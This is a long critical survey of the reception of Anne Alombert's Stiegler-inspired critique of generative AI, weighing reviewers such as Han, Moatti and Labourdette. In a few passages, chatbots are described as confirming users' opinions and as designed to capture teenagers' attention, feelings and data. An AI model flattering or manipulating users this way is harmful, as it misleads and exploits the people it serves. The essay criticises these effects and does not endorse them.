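# Reception and criticisms of Anne Alombert's Stieglerian critique of AI

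## What Alombert argues and the terms she takes from Stiegler

Anne Alombert is a French philosopher who teaches at Université Paris 8 and writes about how digital technology affects thinking and social life. Her main influence is Bernard Stiegler (1952–2020), a French philosopher of technology with whom she worked. She has applied his vocabulary to social networks and, since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, to generative AI. Université Paris 8's profile *Anne Alombert* lists her as a member from 2021 to 2025 of the Conseil national du numérique, which advised the French government on digital questions.

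Most of the responses concern four books. *Schizophrénie numérique* (Allia, 2023) deals with digital media and the "crisis of the mind". Alombert wrote *Le capital que je ne suis pas !* (Fayard, 2024) with the economist Gaël Giraud. *De la bêtise artificielle* (Allia, 2025) is about generative AI, and *Penser avec Bernard Stiegler* (PUF, 2025) is a study of Stiegler's thought. In *Now Online*, K. Verlag announced Daniel Ross's English translation of the first book for May 2025, but the publisher's page for *Digital Schizophrenia & Other Essays* now lists it for 11 September 2026. An English review appeared well over a year before that date.

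Alombert argues that human thinking has always relied on external supports such as writing, and that every such support can strengthen or damage the people who use it. In her view, generative AI takes over expression itself, and people who leave expression to it lose the ability to express themselves. She argues that private owners in pursuit of profit make the technology more damaging, and that other designs could reverse this.

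### Writing as remedy and poison

Alombert usually begins with a story from the end of Plato's *Phaedrus*. The Egyptian god Theuth, inventor of writing, calculation, geometry and astronomy, presents writing to King Thamus as a remedy for memory. The claim has some merit because, as Alombert explains in her February 2025 essay *L'intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?*, living memory is inexact and dies with its owner, while written records hold more, are more precise and outlive the people who made them. Thamus, who has no invention to promote, considers the consequences and warns that citizens who can rely on written records will stop exercising their memories and will repeat by heart things they have not understood.

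Alombert argues from this that people lose memory, that culture stops renewing itself because people repeat stored knowledge instead of reinterpreting it, and that the sophists, who sold persuasive speeches on either side of any question, gain an opening. Thamus's speech itself is about forgetfulness and a false show of wisdom. The sophists come from Plato's wider quarrel with them, and the point about cultural renewal is largely Alombert's own.

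The Greek word for what Theuth offers is *pharmakon*, which means both remedy and poison. Jacques Derrida made this double meaning the centre of a 1968 essay on the dialogue. Stiegler then extended the idea to all recording technologies, from the alphabet through radio and television to data and algorithms. Alombert (2024), in *Panser les écrans et les esprits*, describes some of the history between Plato and the smartphone, including Kant's worry in 1784 about readers who rely on a book instead of their own understanding, and Günther Anders's in 1956 about tourists who fail to experience the moment because they are photographing it.

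Alombert concludes that there is no pure "augmentation" of human abilities, since each gain brings some loss. She also concludes that the useful question about a technology is how it helps and harms minds and societies, not whether it is good or bad in itself. She calls this kind of criticism pharmacological.

### Organology, and why a chair neither sits nor stands

This matters only if minds depend on things outside the head. Stiegler called the study of that dependence organology. It treats bodies, tools and institutions as one system in which each shapes the others. In the simplest case, memory, a person relies on a brain but also on an alphabet, a notebook, a phone and other people. Alombert draws support from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky and the anthropologist Jack Goody, who studied how language and writing change the way people think, and from Maryanne Wolf, a reading researcher who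 argues that the move from print to screens alters connections in the brain.

In *Aux miroirs de l'Intelligence Artificielle* (Alombert, Verdier and Lemoine, 2026), a conversation with the former French digital ambassador Henri Verdier and the entrepreneur Philippe Lemoine, Alombert concludes that there is no purely human intelligence and that intelligence has always been artificial, from knapped flints to ChatGPT.

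This is why she rejects the question of whether machines are intelligent or stupid. She told Verdier and Lemoine that one might as well ask whether a chair is sitting or standing. People think with the help of tools, just as they sit on chairs, so pitting "human intelligence" against "machine intelligence" treats two parts of one system as rivals.

The comparison proves less than it seems to, because a defender of machine intelligence would deny that "intelligent" is that sort of word. Her supporting argument comes from Gilbert Simondon, a French philosopher of technical objects. A pocket calculator and a person can reach the same sum by different operations, so identical results do not prove identical processes. That seems right, but it leaves open whether a different process might still count as intelligent.

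Alombert also has a separate political objection. In the February 2025 essay she quotes a 1980 lecture by Georges Canguilhem, a philosopher of biology, who complained that phrases such as "artificial brain" began as legitimate scientific models and ended up as advertising that hid the decision-makers behind the machine. She argues that debating whether software is conscious distracts the public from who owns it, and that a society that thinks of people as calculating machines will find it harder to say why better calculating machines shouldn't replace them.

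### What people lose when they delegate expression

Proletarianisation is Stiegler's word for the loss of a skill or form of knowledge by people who hand it over to a machine. He took it from Marx, for whom the craft worker's know-how passes into the machine tool and leaves the worker to tend it. In *Pharmacologie de l' « intelligence artificielle »*, Alombert (2025) adds the condition that the person cannot take the knowledge back in. Someone who writes a thing down can relearn it by rereading it, but someone who has a chatbot write all their letters becomes no better able to write one.

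Writing let people externalise memory. Alombert argues that with ChatGPT they externalise expression, which calls on more of the mind. A person writing to somebody draws on memories and has to imagine a reader. No two people have the same memories or desires, so no two write alike. A large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, replaces this with a calculation. She compares it to autocomplete on a phone.

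In the conversation with Verdier and Lemoine, Alombert claims that algorithms always predict whatever is most probable, and much of her argument depends on the word "always". New theorems, styles of painting and ways of cooking all start as departures from the norm. If predictive systems filter out these departures, culture loses its source of change, and the loss compounds once developers train new models on text that older models produced.

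Lemoine asked how this differs from weather forecasting, which also predicts from a model but which nobody accuses of standardising the weather. Alombert answers that a forecast does not produce the storm, whereas autocomplete helps produce the message it predicts, because the user accepts the suggestion. She calls predictions that come true partly because the software made them "performative".

Alombert grants that prediction works well on large groups. One can safely say, for example, that nearly everyone will get up and go to work. But prediction fails on the man who stays at home one morning, after a nightmare or because he can't stand his boss any longer, and perhaps changes his life. She fears that people surrounded by performative predictions will drift towards the average and break from their routines in this way less often.

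Alombert extends her argument from language to social skills. People learn to get on with others through practice, because others disagree, misunderstand and don't always want to listen. A chatbot is available at any hour and requires no patience or empathy, so she expects heavy users to lose these skills much as they lose the habit of writing. As evidence of the cognitive loss, she cites an MIT preprint on "cognitive debt" among ChatGPT users, but concedes that the study may not be representative.

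### How a two-sided technology becomes a poison

Alombert condemns current AI on economic grounds, not because it is a pharmakon, since writing was one too. She told Verdier and Lemoine that algorithmic technology is two-sided, but that it becomes a poison when private actors appropriate it for profit at the population's expense, which she thinks is happening now. She calls the industrial and economic model behind current generative AI "intrinsically toxic". In her February 2025 essay, she had written that the toxic effects are *not* intrinsic to digital writing. The two statements are compatible, because the first is about a business model and the second about a technology, but each gives a different impression of her position when read alone.

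Alombert criticises the AI business model as extractive because companies take text from Wikipedia, newspapers and digitised books without paying for its renewal, much as data centres consume water and metals. She argues that companies also profit from users' dependence, with chatbots building what she calls an economy of attachment. Commercial social networks had already built an economy of attention, using algorithms that recommend whatever keeps people watching.

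Alombert argues that whether a "pharmakon" acts as a remedy or a poison depends on what its designers build it to do, not on the dose or on how well people use a neutral tool. With colleagues and a software developer, she worked on a tool that automatically transcribes videos so that a researcher can search for a word and jump to the moment when somebody says it. She contrasts this use of AI, which extends the researcher's own search, with a chatbot that replaces the search by answering the question outright and giving no sources.

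There is a tension in Alombert's argument about ownership. If predicting from probabilities inherently flattens language, a publicly owned chatbot would flatten it too, so ownership cannot be the whole problem. Yet in a passage of *De la bêtise artificielle* that Lemoine read back to her, Alombert blames the exclusive appropriation of digital technologies by near-monopolies, not the technologies themselves. She seems to answer that ownership, business model and technical function must change together, which is consistent but makes it hard to tell how much of the harm she would attribute to each.

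### "Digital schizophrenia" and "artificial stupidity"

"Digital schizophrenia", one of Alombert's two best-known phrases, names a split between enthusiasm and fear in how societies regard digital technology. It is easily misread as a diagnosis of people who spend too long online. The most compact definition comes from a review, *Digital Schizophrenia & Other Essays by Anne Alombert* (Han, 2025), which describes enthusiastic acolytes of AI on one side and people who worry that it may destroy the world on the other. Elsewhere, the review identifies the second camp with a rather different group, people who see AI as an affront to the sanctity of human life.

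Alombert made the same point herself, without using the term, in an interview about the book for En Question's *La résistance, germe de l'espérance ?* (2023). She said that people end up talking about "the digital" in general, in either a completely naive progressive spirit or a completely reactive, declinist one. The theme recurs in the publicity for *Penser l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), a volume of twenty contributions that she co-edited with Leveau-Vallier and Loreaux. The volume is presented as a way past the "false alternative" between fascination and rejection.

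Alombert objects partly that the two camps can share a premise. The futurist Raymond Kurzweil looks forward to machines that surpass human abilities, while the open letter that Elon Musk and others signed in March 2023 warned of digital minds that might threaten humanity. She treats both views as the same mythology. Neither addresses how automated text already affects the people who read and write it.

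Alombert uses "artificial stupidity" (*bêtise artificielle*) to mean a collective loss of meaning, in which people lose mental capacities while automated content drowns out anything distinctive. Her examples are machine-made tracks flooding music platforms and machine-written papers flooding scientific journals. The term does not mean that the machines are stupid, since by her own argument they can be neither stupid nor clever. She admits that the title was a little provocative, and the publicity has sometimes been blunter than she is. Citéphilo's *La bêtise artificielle* (2025), the announcement of a talk she gave in November 2025, opens with the claims that artificial intelligence does not exist and that artificial stupidity is the mark of the age.

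### What she proposes instead

Stiegler distinguished adapting to a technology, which means taking it as the industry supplies it, from adopting it, which means limiting it and reshaping it to local needs. Alombert rejects both passive adaptation and refusal. Her main proposals are these:

- Public support for contributory platforms, meaning digital tools that help people produce knowledge or care together. On Wikipedia, contributors debate and correct each other's text under open rules. Pol.is gathers opinions on political proposals and looks for agreement across opposed groups. Tournesol recommends videos on the basis of citizens' judgements of their quality, and not of how many people have watched them.
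- "Algorithmic pluralism", which she helped to develop at the Conseil national du numérique. The law would oblige commercial social networks to let outside organisations supply recommendation algorithms, so that TikTok or X would no longer be the only one choosing what its users see.
- Small, specialised models that run locally on controlled data, in place of the pursuit of artificial general intelligence.
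- No first-person "I" for chatbots. A system that states "I am not a human" has already undone the disclaimer with its first word, and she would treat the pronoun as a deceptive interface of the kind that European law already restricts on online platforms.
- A common fund, which she proposed with Giraud, into which generative AI companies would pay to finance new cultural work and contributory platforms.

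A legislature could write the rule on recommendation algorithms or the ban on "I" fairly directly. The platforms exist and work, but they don't do a chatbot's jobs, such as drafting a covering letter. Alombert more or less accepts this. When Lemoine asked whether AI could exist in an entirely different form, Alombert said yes, but she meant other algorithmic technologies, not generative AI as people now know it. She does leave some room for language models. She cites with approval a project by the artist Judith Deschamps, who trained a model on her conversations with elderly people, some of them ill, so that it could help them tell their own stories.

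## How reviewers received the books and their vocabulary

Alombert's books have attracted few reviews, and much of the French discussion of them has taken place in interviews, which give her room to explain herself but rarely end in a verdict on the book. She discussed *Schizophrénie numérique* with *En Question* in 2023. *Entretien avec Anne Alombert et Gaël Giraud* (Alombert, Giraud and Pontoizeau, 2026) appeared in an issue of *Cahiers de Psychologie Politique* on artificial intelligence.

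The conversation that Alombert and colleagues published in June 2026 comes closer to a review, because Philippe Lemoine had read *De la bêtise artificielle* carefully and gave his opinion of it. He found the opening pages far more nuanced than the title. He also admired a sentence in which she argues that the real danger is the loss of individual ways of speaking, not the "technological singularity", the supposed moment when machines escape human control. He was friendly, but he asked her his question about weather forecasts twice, which is more pressure than she faces in the French notices.

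### Reviews and notices in French

Adrien Tallent, a doctoral student in philosophy, reviewed *Le capital que je ne suis pas !* for the monthly *Esprit* in November 2024. He was already writing there about the power of technology companies. His page on the journal platform Cairn.info lists articles on Elon Musk, Facebook and Olympic surveillance, as well as his introduction to a group of articles on AI in April 2025.

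*Penser l'intelligence artificielle*, a volume Alombert co-edited, received two short notices in 2026, both of which are on the website of its publisher, Les Presses du réel. Publishers have little reason to post bad notices, so these are weak evidence of how readers in general judged the book.

The longer notice of Alombert and colleagues' volume is signed only "AC". AC likes the book's attention to democracy and culture over technical performance, and calls it analytical, demanding and accessible. AC gives the warmest praise to the artist Judith Deschamps for her chapter on whether AI can teach people to grow old. AC also singles out chapters on memory and on images made to capture attention, but does not discuss Alombert's own contribution.

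Les Presses du réel's *Au-delà des mythes de l'IA*, signed "A. B.-K.", mostly describes the book and finds no fault with it. It places the book between naive fascination and simplistic rejection, much as an earlier press release did from EUR ArTeC (2026), the research school behind the series. The resemblance suggests that A. B.-K. was working from the publicity.

### Han's review of the English translation

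Jason Q. Han, a doctoral student in English at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wrote the fullest response in English. Han reviewed *Digital Schizophrenia & Other Essays* for the journal *Alienocene* in April 2025, before the translation came out. The book's publisher, K. Verlag, advertised the review and praised its "sharp, politically attuned lens".

Han brings political commitments to the book, holding that an emancipatory AI would require an end to both the profit motive and "transhumanist libertarianism". Han adds a condition from Simondon, who argued that common ownership of machines would not reduce alienation unless people also came to understand them. Han presents Alombert's essays as a step towards that understanding. This reading is helpful because it explains why a publicly owned chatbot would not satisfy Alombert.

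Han most welcomes Alombert's shift from asking what AI is to asking what it does, which one can study without deciding whether ChatGPT thinks. Alombert treats mind as something that goes on between people, through language and media, so in her view a company that builds "persuasive technologies" is working directly on minds. She takes the term from the behaviour researcher B. J. Fogg. Han also notes her attention to energy use and to the Kenyan workers who filtered material for less than two dollars an hour.

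However, the change of question is less complete than Han suggests. Alombert describes an effect when she writes that users delegate "synthesis, reflection and imagination" to ChatGPT, but she also makes a claim about what the software is, namely that it only calculates and never interprets. Her fear for human interpretation rests partly on that claim.

Alombert connects AI with "nudge" theory, which holds that people often choose badly and that somebody should arrange their surroundings so that they choose better. Han's one substantial addition is to point out that Alombert does not mention an older version of this idea, in *Public Opinion* (1922) by the American journalist Walter Lippmann. Its first chapter contrasts the world outside with the pictures in people's heads, and Han takes the book's thesis to be that journalism must correct citizens' mistaken pictures.

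Lippmann in fact doubted that newspapers could do the job, and wanted independent experts to supply officials with reliable information. This makes him a better precedent, because experts who work around the unreliable judgement of ordinary citizens are closer to what Alombert fears from AI. He also complicates her history a little. According to Han, she traces current talk about AI to neoliberalism and cognitive science, but Lippmann's *Public Opinion* is older than both. She could still count him as a forerunner of neoliberalism, since the early neoliberals who met in Paris in 1938 named their colloquium after him.

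Han ends by discussing the word "schizophrenia", which Alombert uses for a split in opinion that she wants to get past. Han compares this use with *Anti-Oedipus*, in which Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari took the schizophrenic as a guide whose experience doesn't fit the family drama of psychoanalysis and so reveals what it leaves out. Han thinks the present split could be similarly revealing, because AI's promoters have extended the picture of the mind as a computer beyond where it is useful, and people may now look for a better one.

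Alombert's use of "schizophrenia" has little in common with Deleuze and Guattari's. They were not describing a society in two minds about something, and she does not recommend being in two minds. Clinical schizophrenia is not a split between two attitudes either, but Han does not object to this or any other term in the book, including "pharmakon". That may be because Han also likes elaborate vocabulary, and writes of "a further etiolation of the terrestrial circumstance".

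### The case against Stiegler's jargon

Stiegler drew harsher criticism from Alexandre Moatti (2017), whose essay *Bernard Stiegler* (subtitled "lost in disruption ?") attacked both his language and his public role. *Carnet Zilsel*, a blog on science and society, published the essay on 16 September 2017, and the website Rhuthmos reprinted it in January 2018. Its one-line abstract describes a "critical epistemological study", but Moatti's tone is much more hostile than that description suggests.

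Moatti allows that Stiegler may have built a real philosophy in his earlier work, but objects to his interviews, lectures and popular interventions of the previous five years. He thinks Stiegler had moved in them from reasoned thought to ideology while trading on the reputation of the earlier books. He also complains that recurring terms such as "protention" (anticipation), "dénoétisation" (loss of the capacity to think) and "tertiary digital retentions" (memories stored in digital form) work as rallying cries, and that Stiegler stretches his analogies too far.

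Moatti quotes a sentence that he says he picked at random from a collective volume on the digital humanities. In it, Stiegler defines thought as combining "idiolectal" processes of categorisation with "hypomnesic traces" and "circuits of transindividuation" to form new circuits of transindividuation. Stiegler seems to mean that people think by combining categories formed from their own memories with written records and meanings that others already share, and that the result can become a new shared meaning. This is a sensible idea, but his wording makes it needlessly hard to understand.

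Scholars who take Stiegler seriously have also had doubts about his late work, though more about its rigour than its vocabulary. In *Crediting Stiegler*, Gerald Moore describes the case made in the opening papers of a special issue on "The Truth of Stiegler": the more Stiegler wrote about the collapse of society, the further he risked straying from the rigour of his early ideas, and although he criticised computational capitalism for pursuing certainty, he was arguably just as dogmatic about his own conclusions.

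### How much of this applies to Alombert

The reviewers Han, AC and A. B.-K. do not call Alombert's prose opaque, although she wrote *Bifurquer* (2020) with Stiegler and a collective called Internation. Moatti was writing before any of her books came out. For now, the charge that she is obscure is an inference from Stiegler's reputation.

Alombert writes more simply for general readers than for academics. Her July 2025 journal article has "pharmacologie" and "psycho-socio-pathologie" in its title, though the Gymnase de Nyon, a Swiss upper-secondary school, still put a copy on its course website. Her February 2025 essay for general readers opens with a long sentence that most of them could follow. In it, she complains that people describe digital products such as smartphones, smart cities, machine learning and conversational agents as if they had minds.

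In conversation, Alombert usually explains Stiegler's terms, as she did with "organological" for Verdier and Lemoine. But she sometimes uses jargon without explaining it, as when she warned them, "to put it quickly", of "narcissistic impasses and relational aporias".

Another of Moatti's complaints about Stiegler applies better to Alombert. He wrote that Stiegler published a book every nine months, and thought this blurred the line between promoting a book and analysing it. The publications page at Université Paris 8 lists five books by Alombert between 2023 and 2025, or about one every seven months, though the two from Allia are short and she co-wrote another with Giraud. Books published at that rate are hard to review properly, and interviews take less time.

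### "Proletarianise" in ordinary words

A fair way to test Alombert's vocabulary is to restate one of her claims plainly and see what meaning is lost. A typical claim, from Citéphilo's announcement of her talk, is that the simulation of people's expressive capacities (writing, speaking, creating) leads to their "prolétarisation". In plain terms, this would mean that people who let a chatbot write for them gradually become unable to write for themselves. Alombert put it almost as plainly when she told Verdier and Lemoine that people who keep delegating expression become unable to do without the technology.

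The plain version loses Marx's point that whoever owns the machine can set the terms. Keeping that point requires a second sentence, saying that the company that owns the chatbot now supplies a substitute for the ability its users have lost. The extra sentence seems worth adding to avoid a difficult word.

Calling chatbot users "proletarianised" also likens them to earlier displaced workers, a comparison that needs an argument. Many people choose to ask ChatGPT for help with a letter, whereas employers imposed machines on craft workers. A well-paid lawyer who can no longer write a letter unaided has also not joined the proletariat in Marx's sense.

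Putting Citéphilo's version in plain words also exposes a gap, because simulating an ability does not remove it. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and people still play chess. People lose an ability only if they stop practising it, so the claim needs evidence about how much they delegate and whether they get worse at the task as a result. Alombert's own wording includes this step because she starts from delegation. The technical term makes the step easy to skip, since it already implies that somebody has handed the skill over.

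She sometimes stretches the word further. She told Verdier and Lemoine that chatbots risk "proletarianising us socially", and immediately added "desocialising us". She could have dropped the first phrase, because the second expresses the whole point.

"Pharmakon" causes a different problem. Lemoine took it to mean a substance that heals or harms depending on the dose. Alombert emphasizes design and ownership, but the word brings medicines to mind, and their dose matters a great deal. In her reply, she addressed his main question, why she had stressed the poison, but did not correct his definition. If a careful and sympathetic reader can finish her book thinking that it all depends on the dose, the word is misleading even though it is easy to define.

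The medical vocabulary still has some value. Describing a technology as a drug prompts readers to ask about dependence, treatment and side effects more readily than talking about its "advantages and disadvantages" would. But readers then have to work out which parts of the comparison Alombert accepts.

### Stretched analogies and the question about Lacan

Moatti's complaint about analogies applies to Alombert more clearly than his complaint about jargon does. Lemoine suggested to her that data resembles soil, which loses its fertility after too much ploughing and harvesting. She agreed completely, since the comparison fits her criticism of AI companies as extractive.

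Unlike harvesting a field, though, copying a Wikipedia article doesn't use it up. People might lose the willingness to write new articles if nobody pays them or reads their work, and machine-made text might make the remaining good material hard to find. Alombert raises both worries, and both are reasonable, but the first is about incentives and the second is closer to pollution. They call for different remedies, and her proposed common fund would mainly help with the first.

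Lemoine was willing to take analogy further than Alombert was. He was surprised that *De la bêtise artificielle*, which draws on the psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott, never cites Jacques Lacan. Lacan distinguished three orders of experience. Roughly, the symbolic is the shared system of language and law, the imaginary is the images people identify with, and the real is whatever escapes both.

Lemoine argued from the history of AI that it had left the symbolic for the imaginary. Researchers had long tried to write formal rules for language, which he regards as a symbolic approach. Google's Word2Vec software then represented words as points in a space, so that a program could measure the distances between them as if language were a picture. He also noted that Nvidia, whose chips power generative AI, started by making graphics cards for video games.

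Alombert replied that she did not know Lacan's work well enough to use it and had relied instead on Pierre Legendre, a legal historian and psychoanalyst whom Lacan influenced. From Legendre she takes a version of the "mirror stage", in which a child learns to recognise itself in its reflection while also seeing that the reflection is only an image. This difference between self and image allows people to think and talk about themselves, and helps them recognise that they need others. Alombert argues that a chatbot also reflects its user, but that users mistake it for another person, much as Narcissus mistook his reflection for someone else.

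Her caution about Lacan looks wise, because Lemoine's argument relies on two meanings of "image". Lacan was interested in how people identify with images, while the "space" in Word2Vec consists of lists of numbers that nobody needs to look at. Nvidia's chips suit AI because they perform many simple calculations at once, which video games also require.

When Lemoine returned to the subject, Alombert mentioned Jean Baudrillard's work on simulation and then offered a simpler distinction that can be followed without having read Lacan. Symbols depend on a third party, such as a language, that connects people to each other, whereas a commercial chatbot leaves only a customer and a product.

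Her comparison of chatbots to a mirror also has a weakness, because she says that they calculate from all the language companies can collect, and something made from everybody's language does not obviously reflect the person typing. Elsewhere in the conversation she says that chatbots confirm people's opinions, which is more accurate and does not depend on psychoanalysis.

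## Is the critique hostile to technology?

Nobody appears to have accused Alombert in print of being hostile to technology as such, though the title *De la bêtise artificielle* might lead people to expect it. Philippe Lemoine came closest when he asked why she treats AI as a poison from the start, in the conversation that Alombert and colleagues published in June 2026. Benoît Labourdette, a French filmmaker who writes about digital culture, thinks she overlooks what people can gain from AI, but he doesn't call her hostile to technology either.

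It would be hard to call Alombert hostile to technology, since she thinks that human intelligence has depended on tools since the Stone Age. It is less clear whether she sees any good in generative AI, which is what most people now mean by "AI".

### The dispute over the title

Stiegler held that every technology can heal or harm, and Lemoine thought this ought to rule out a one-sided verdict. He asked why Alombert dropped the nuance for AI and began with the poison. Alombert replied that she had chosen the title to counter promotional talk, above all techno-solutionism, the belief that supplying a technology can solve social problems. She stressed the poison because promoters already advertise the remedy, offering chatbots to lonely people and to schools that lack teachers, and companion robots to care homes that lack staff.

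That is a reasonable defence of a title, which has room for only one side, but it works less well for the argument, because a chatbot does the same harm whether or not its makers oversell it. Alombert also blames the business model rather than algorithmic technology as such, and that answer doesn't depend on anyone's advertising.

In their introduction to a set of articles on Stiegler, Raimondi and Levillain (2021) say that his criticism aimed to help people take over and change technologies, not to reject them. They add that, for Stiegler, criticism also had to grasp the curative and toxic sides of a technology "in the same gesture".

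Alombert shares the first aim. In an abstract about online debate, Alombert (2023) maintained that digital technologies still have potential even though "computational capitalism" has appropriated them. She asked whether platforms could help people compare interpretations, not only spread information or follow personalities.

She has more trouble with the "same gesture", because she tends to find the poison in one set of products and the remedy in another. In the conversation with Lemoine and Henri Verdier, her good examples included Wikipedia as well as Entourage and BipPop, which put volunteers in touch with isolated people, but none of these is a chatbot. She holds that every gain brings some loss, yet she says little about what Wikipedia's readers lose. Presumably, always having an encyclopedia at hand weakens their memory in the way Thamus feared.

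Alombert even doubted, admitting she was being provocative, that generative AI is much of an innovation. She argued that people could already write novels and recipes before ChatGPT, but nobody could write an encyclopedia with millions of contributors before Wikipedia. The comparison isn't quite fair, because she judges ChatGPT by what it produces and Wikipedia by how people produce it. Encyclopedias existed before Wikipedia, and before chatbots nobody could get a recipe rewritten in seconds, in almost any language, to suit the ingredients they had.

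Grégory Chatonsky, an artist whom EUR ArTeC lists as a contributor to the AI volume Alombert co-edited, has made a related complaint about Stiegler. In *Les deux pharmakon / The Two Pharmakon*, he explains that for Derrida, nobody can separate the remedy from the poison, and a philosopher who writes about writing is also taking the drug. Chatonsky thinks Stiegler turned this into a job for an expert who stands outside the problem and sorts good effects from bad, like a doctor or a pastor.

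Chatonsky then doubts his own charge. He finds passages in which Stiegler admits that every cure is also a pharmakon, and he wonders whether anyone should keep analysing the undecidability of fire while the house burns down. He also notices that he is sorting too when he ranks Derrida above Stiegler. He doesn't mention Alombert, but his complaint fits her rather well, since she sorts product by product. His doubt applies to her too, because a legislature that wants to regulate chatbots has to decide which features are harmful.

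A two-sided view of technology doesn't require an even-handed verdict on each product. Leaded petrol did make engines run better, and the people who campaigned against it didn't hate cars. Alombert also leaves a little room for generative AI, recommending small, specialised models for tasks that people have collectively decided to automate.

On balance, though, Alombert applies the idea that technology is both remedy and poison mostly to algorithms in general rather than to chatbots. This is defensible, but Lemoine had good reason to be surprised, because a reader who has just learned that writing was both remedy and poison will expect to hear the same about ChatGPT.

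### Labourdette on presence and intention

In *Notes for a philosophy at the age of artificial intelligences*, Labourdette (2026) starts from his own daily use of chatbots over more than three years. He describes regular users as "entangled" with AI, meaning that their thinking and the machine's output shape each other until nobody can separate them without loss.

Labourdette disagrees with Alombert mainly about what he calls presence, roughly how attentively a person takes part in what they are doing. He thinks AI can either reduce or increase presence, depending on the purpose people bring to it, not on the tool. If something else keeps a record of a conversation, he can pay more attention to the person he is talking to, but if he hands work to the machine without any purpose, his attention scatters. He rejects both the view he attributes to Alombert, that using AI reduces presence, and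 other critics' assumption that a mere tool leaves it unchanged.

He proposes "enrichment" as the counterpart of proletarianisation. He says that he judged every sentence of the essay himself, but that the machine suggested references and phrasings he wouldn't have found alone. He accepts that Alombert and Stiegler have identified a real loss, and wants to know what makes a given user more likely to lose or gain.

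This is a useful correction, but he offers little evidence for it. He was an experienced writer before chatbots existed, so we can't infer much from his case about a fifteen-year-old who has never written an essay without one. He also says that AI has made scientific articles more numerous and, on average, more rigorous, but he names no study. Alombert thinks that machine-written papers are overwhelming the journals. Both could be partly right, since careful researchers can use the same software to check references that careless ones use to produce bad papers in bulk.

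Labourdette also places himself in a line that runs from Simondon, whom he calls "neither technophile nor technophobe", and places Alombert in Stiegler's branch, "itself an heir to Heidegger". Martin Heidegger argued in 1954 that modern technology leads people to treat everything as resources to calculate and use. Labourdette doesn't say that Alombert inherited a dislike of technology, though a suspicious reader might infer it from this lineage. The writer in her camp whom he finds "excessively dark" is Éric Sadin, who wrote a 2018 book on AI as "radical antihumanism".

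The lines of influence are also less clear-cut than this suggests. Labourdette himself lists Stiegler among the people who took up Simondon's thought, and Stiegler criticised Heidegger for leaving tools out of his account of how people relate to the past. Alombert relies on Simondon for her argument about pocket calculators, and she told Verdier and Lemoine that schools need the "technical culture" Simondon called for.

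Labourdette and Alombert often have similar views on practical questions. Both like the idea of many modest models running on people's own computers. He also begins by rejecting catastrophism and naive enthusiasm, two attitudes that together are almost exactly what she means by digital schizophrenia.

### Is the problem the tool or the user?

The conversation came out less than three weeks after Labourdette's essay. Alombert didn't mention him in it, but she insisted that design matters, and not only use, which is relevant to the question they disagree on.

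Lemoine suggested that people might respond to artificial stupidity with irony and nonconformity. He recalled that nineteenth-century France tried to combat stupidity by celebrating genius, until Flaubert found that valuing idiocy worked better, and so helped prepare the way for Dada and surrealism. Alombert agreed in principle that people should subvert AI, but her example was the video search tool that she and her colleagues had worked on. She wanted people to build something different, not only to use existing AI with a different attitude.

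There is a good argument for Alombert's view. A company that profits from attachment can design a product to influence its users' intentions, so users who are advised to be more purposeful have to resist the work of professionals. Labourdette's example also supports her more than he seems to realise. Software that records a conversation and software that composes a reply do different jobs, so part of the difference he attributes to intention may come from the tool.

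But intention matters too, because one person can ask a chatbot to write an essay while another writes the essay and asks the same chatbot what is wrong with it. Researchers could separate the two influences by giving some people different instructions for the same chatbot, giving others a chatbot that refuses to write for them, and then testing how well everyone writes unaided. Neither Alombert nor Labourdette cites an experiment of this kind.

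### Inclusion and students

Lemoine and Verdier made more progress with Alombert when they asked about particular users. Lemoine observed that French society sorts people by how they present themselves as much as by what they know, and asked whether a technology of imitation could help people who lack the right manner, for instance when they write a CV.

Alombert supposed that AI could be an inclusive tool up to a point, since it might reduce some discrimination and help people who struggle with a language or with the expected style. But she would rather see societies become more inclusive by reducing economic inequality and strengthening public services. She warned that free versions of AI tools may not stay free, that not everyone can afford the best ones, and that users may become dependent on them. She concluded that AI will never be only an inclusive tool.

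Here she does treat a chatbot as remedy and poison at once, but her preferred solution is slow. Someone with poor written French who has to reply to a government office by Friday can't wait for better public services. Proletarianisation is also an awkward description of this person, who has no skill to hand over. The risk is instead that they will never learn to write French well, and a chatbot that explained its corrections might reduce it.

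In *For More Interactions with Machines*, Labourdette (2025) made a more combative version of the argument. He was responding to Léo Bancourt's writing on generative AI and social life at work, not to Alombert. He complained that such critics idealise human relationships, which often involve domination, and ignore what machines offer to excluded people. This is a fair challenge to Alombert's view that people learn social skills from the friction of dealing with each other, because a worker whose boss mocks their spelling probably doesn't need more friction.

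Verdier said that although everyone worries about students cheating, French students very commonly load a course into an AI model and have it coach them for their exams. Alombert agreed, and said that teachers should encourage such active uses. To give students less reason to hand their work to a machine, she suggested marking them on how distinctive their interpretations are and on work they do together, which she thinks nobody can automate. She did not want AI to replace teachers, and she insisted that children learn basic skills first, such as counting on their fingers before they use a calculator and building an argument before they write prompts. Verdier added that French naval officers similarly begin their training on a sailing boat.

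This is the clearest sign that she isn't hostile even to chatbots, but it also creates a difficulty for her. The students are presumably using ordinary commercial products, whose business model she calls intrinsically toxic, yet she wants more of what they are doing. That is hard to explain unless how a tool is used can sometimes matter more than how it is designed. The students are also cramming for the sort of standardised exam she would like to replace, so she may have agreed with Verdier a little too quickly.

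### Anthropic and the talk of "alignment"

Lemoine and Verdier also asked whether a more conscientious company might be part of the answer. Lemoine praised Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, for hiring social scientists and for testing its models in realistic settings, including an AI-run small business that soon went bankrupt. He said it had also lost its Pentagon contracts because it refused to let its products be used for intelligence work or for making killing on the battlefield more efficient. He acknowledged that a cynic might attribute all this to concern for its image.

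Verdier also said he had seen work on "constitutional AI", which he took to mean aligning models with the Constitution of the United States. The constitution is actually a set of principles that Anthropic chose for its own models. This correction helps Alombert's case, since Americans can at least amend their Constitution and argue about it in court.

She replied "why not!" and agreed that it is important to align AI systems with moral values or aims, but said people would first have to agree on those values. She also argued that alignment wouldn't help if a company gave teenagers a chatbot that says "I" to capture their attention, feelings and data, or to show them advertisements. Even if the chatbot conformed perfectly to the company's idea of morality, she wouldn't find the arrangement very moral. She thought people should discuss whether to offer such a product to teenagers at all, and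 with what safeguards, before asking how it should behave.

Her example has more to do with companion apps than with the company Lemoine had asked about, but her point is sound. Talk of alignment can make a product's release seem already decided, leaving only how it behaves to discuss. But she doesn't discuss another meaning of "alignment". Many alignment researchers are trying to ensure that a system does what anyone at all wants, even its own developers. Public agreement about values wouldn't be much use if the software didn't follow them.

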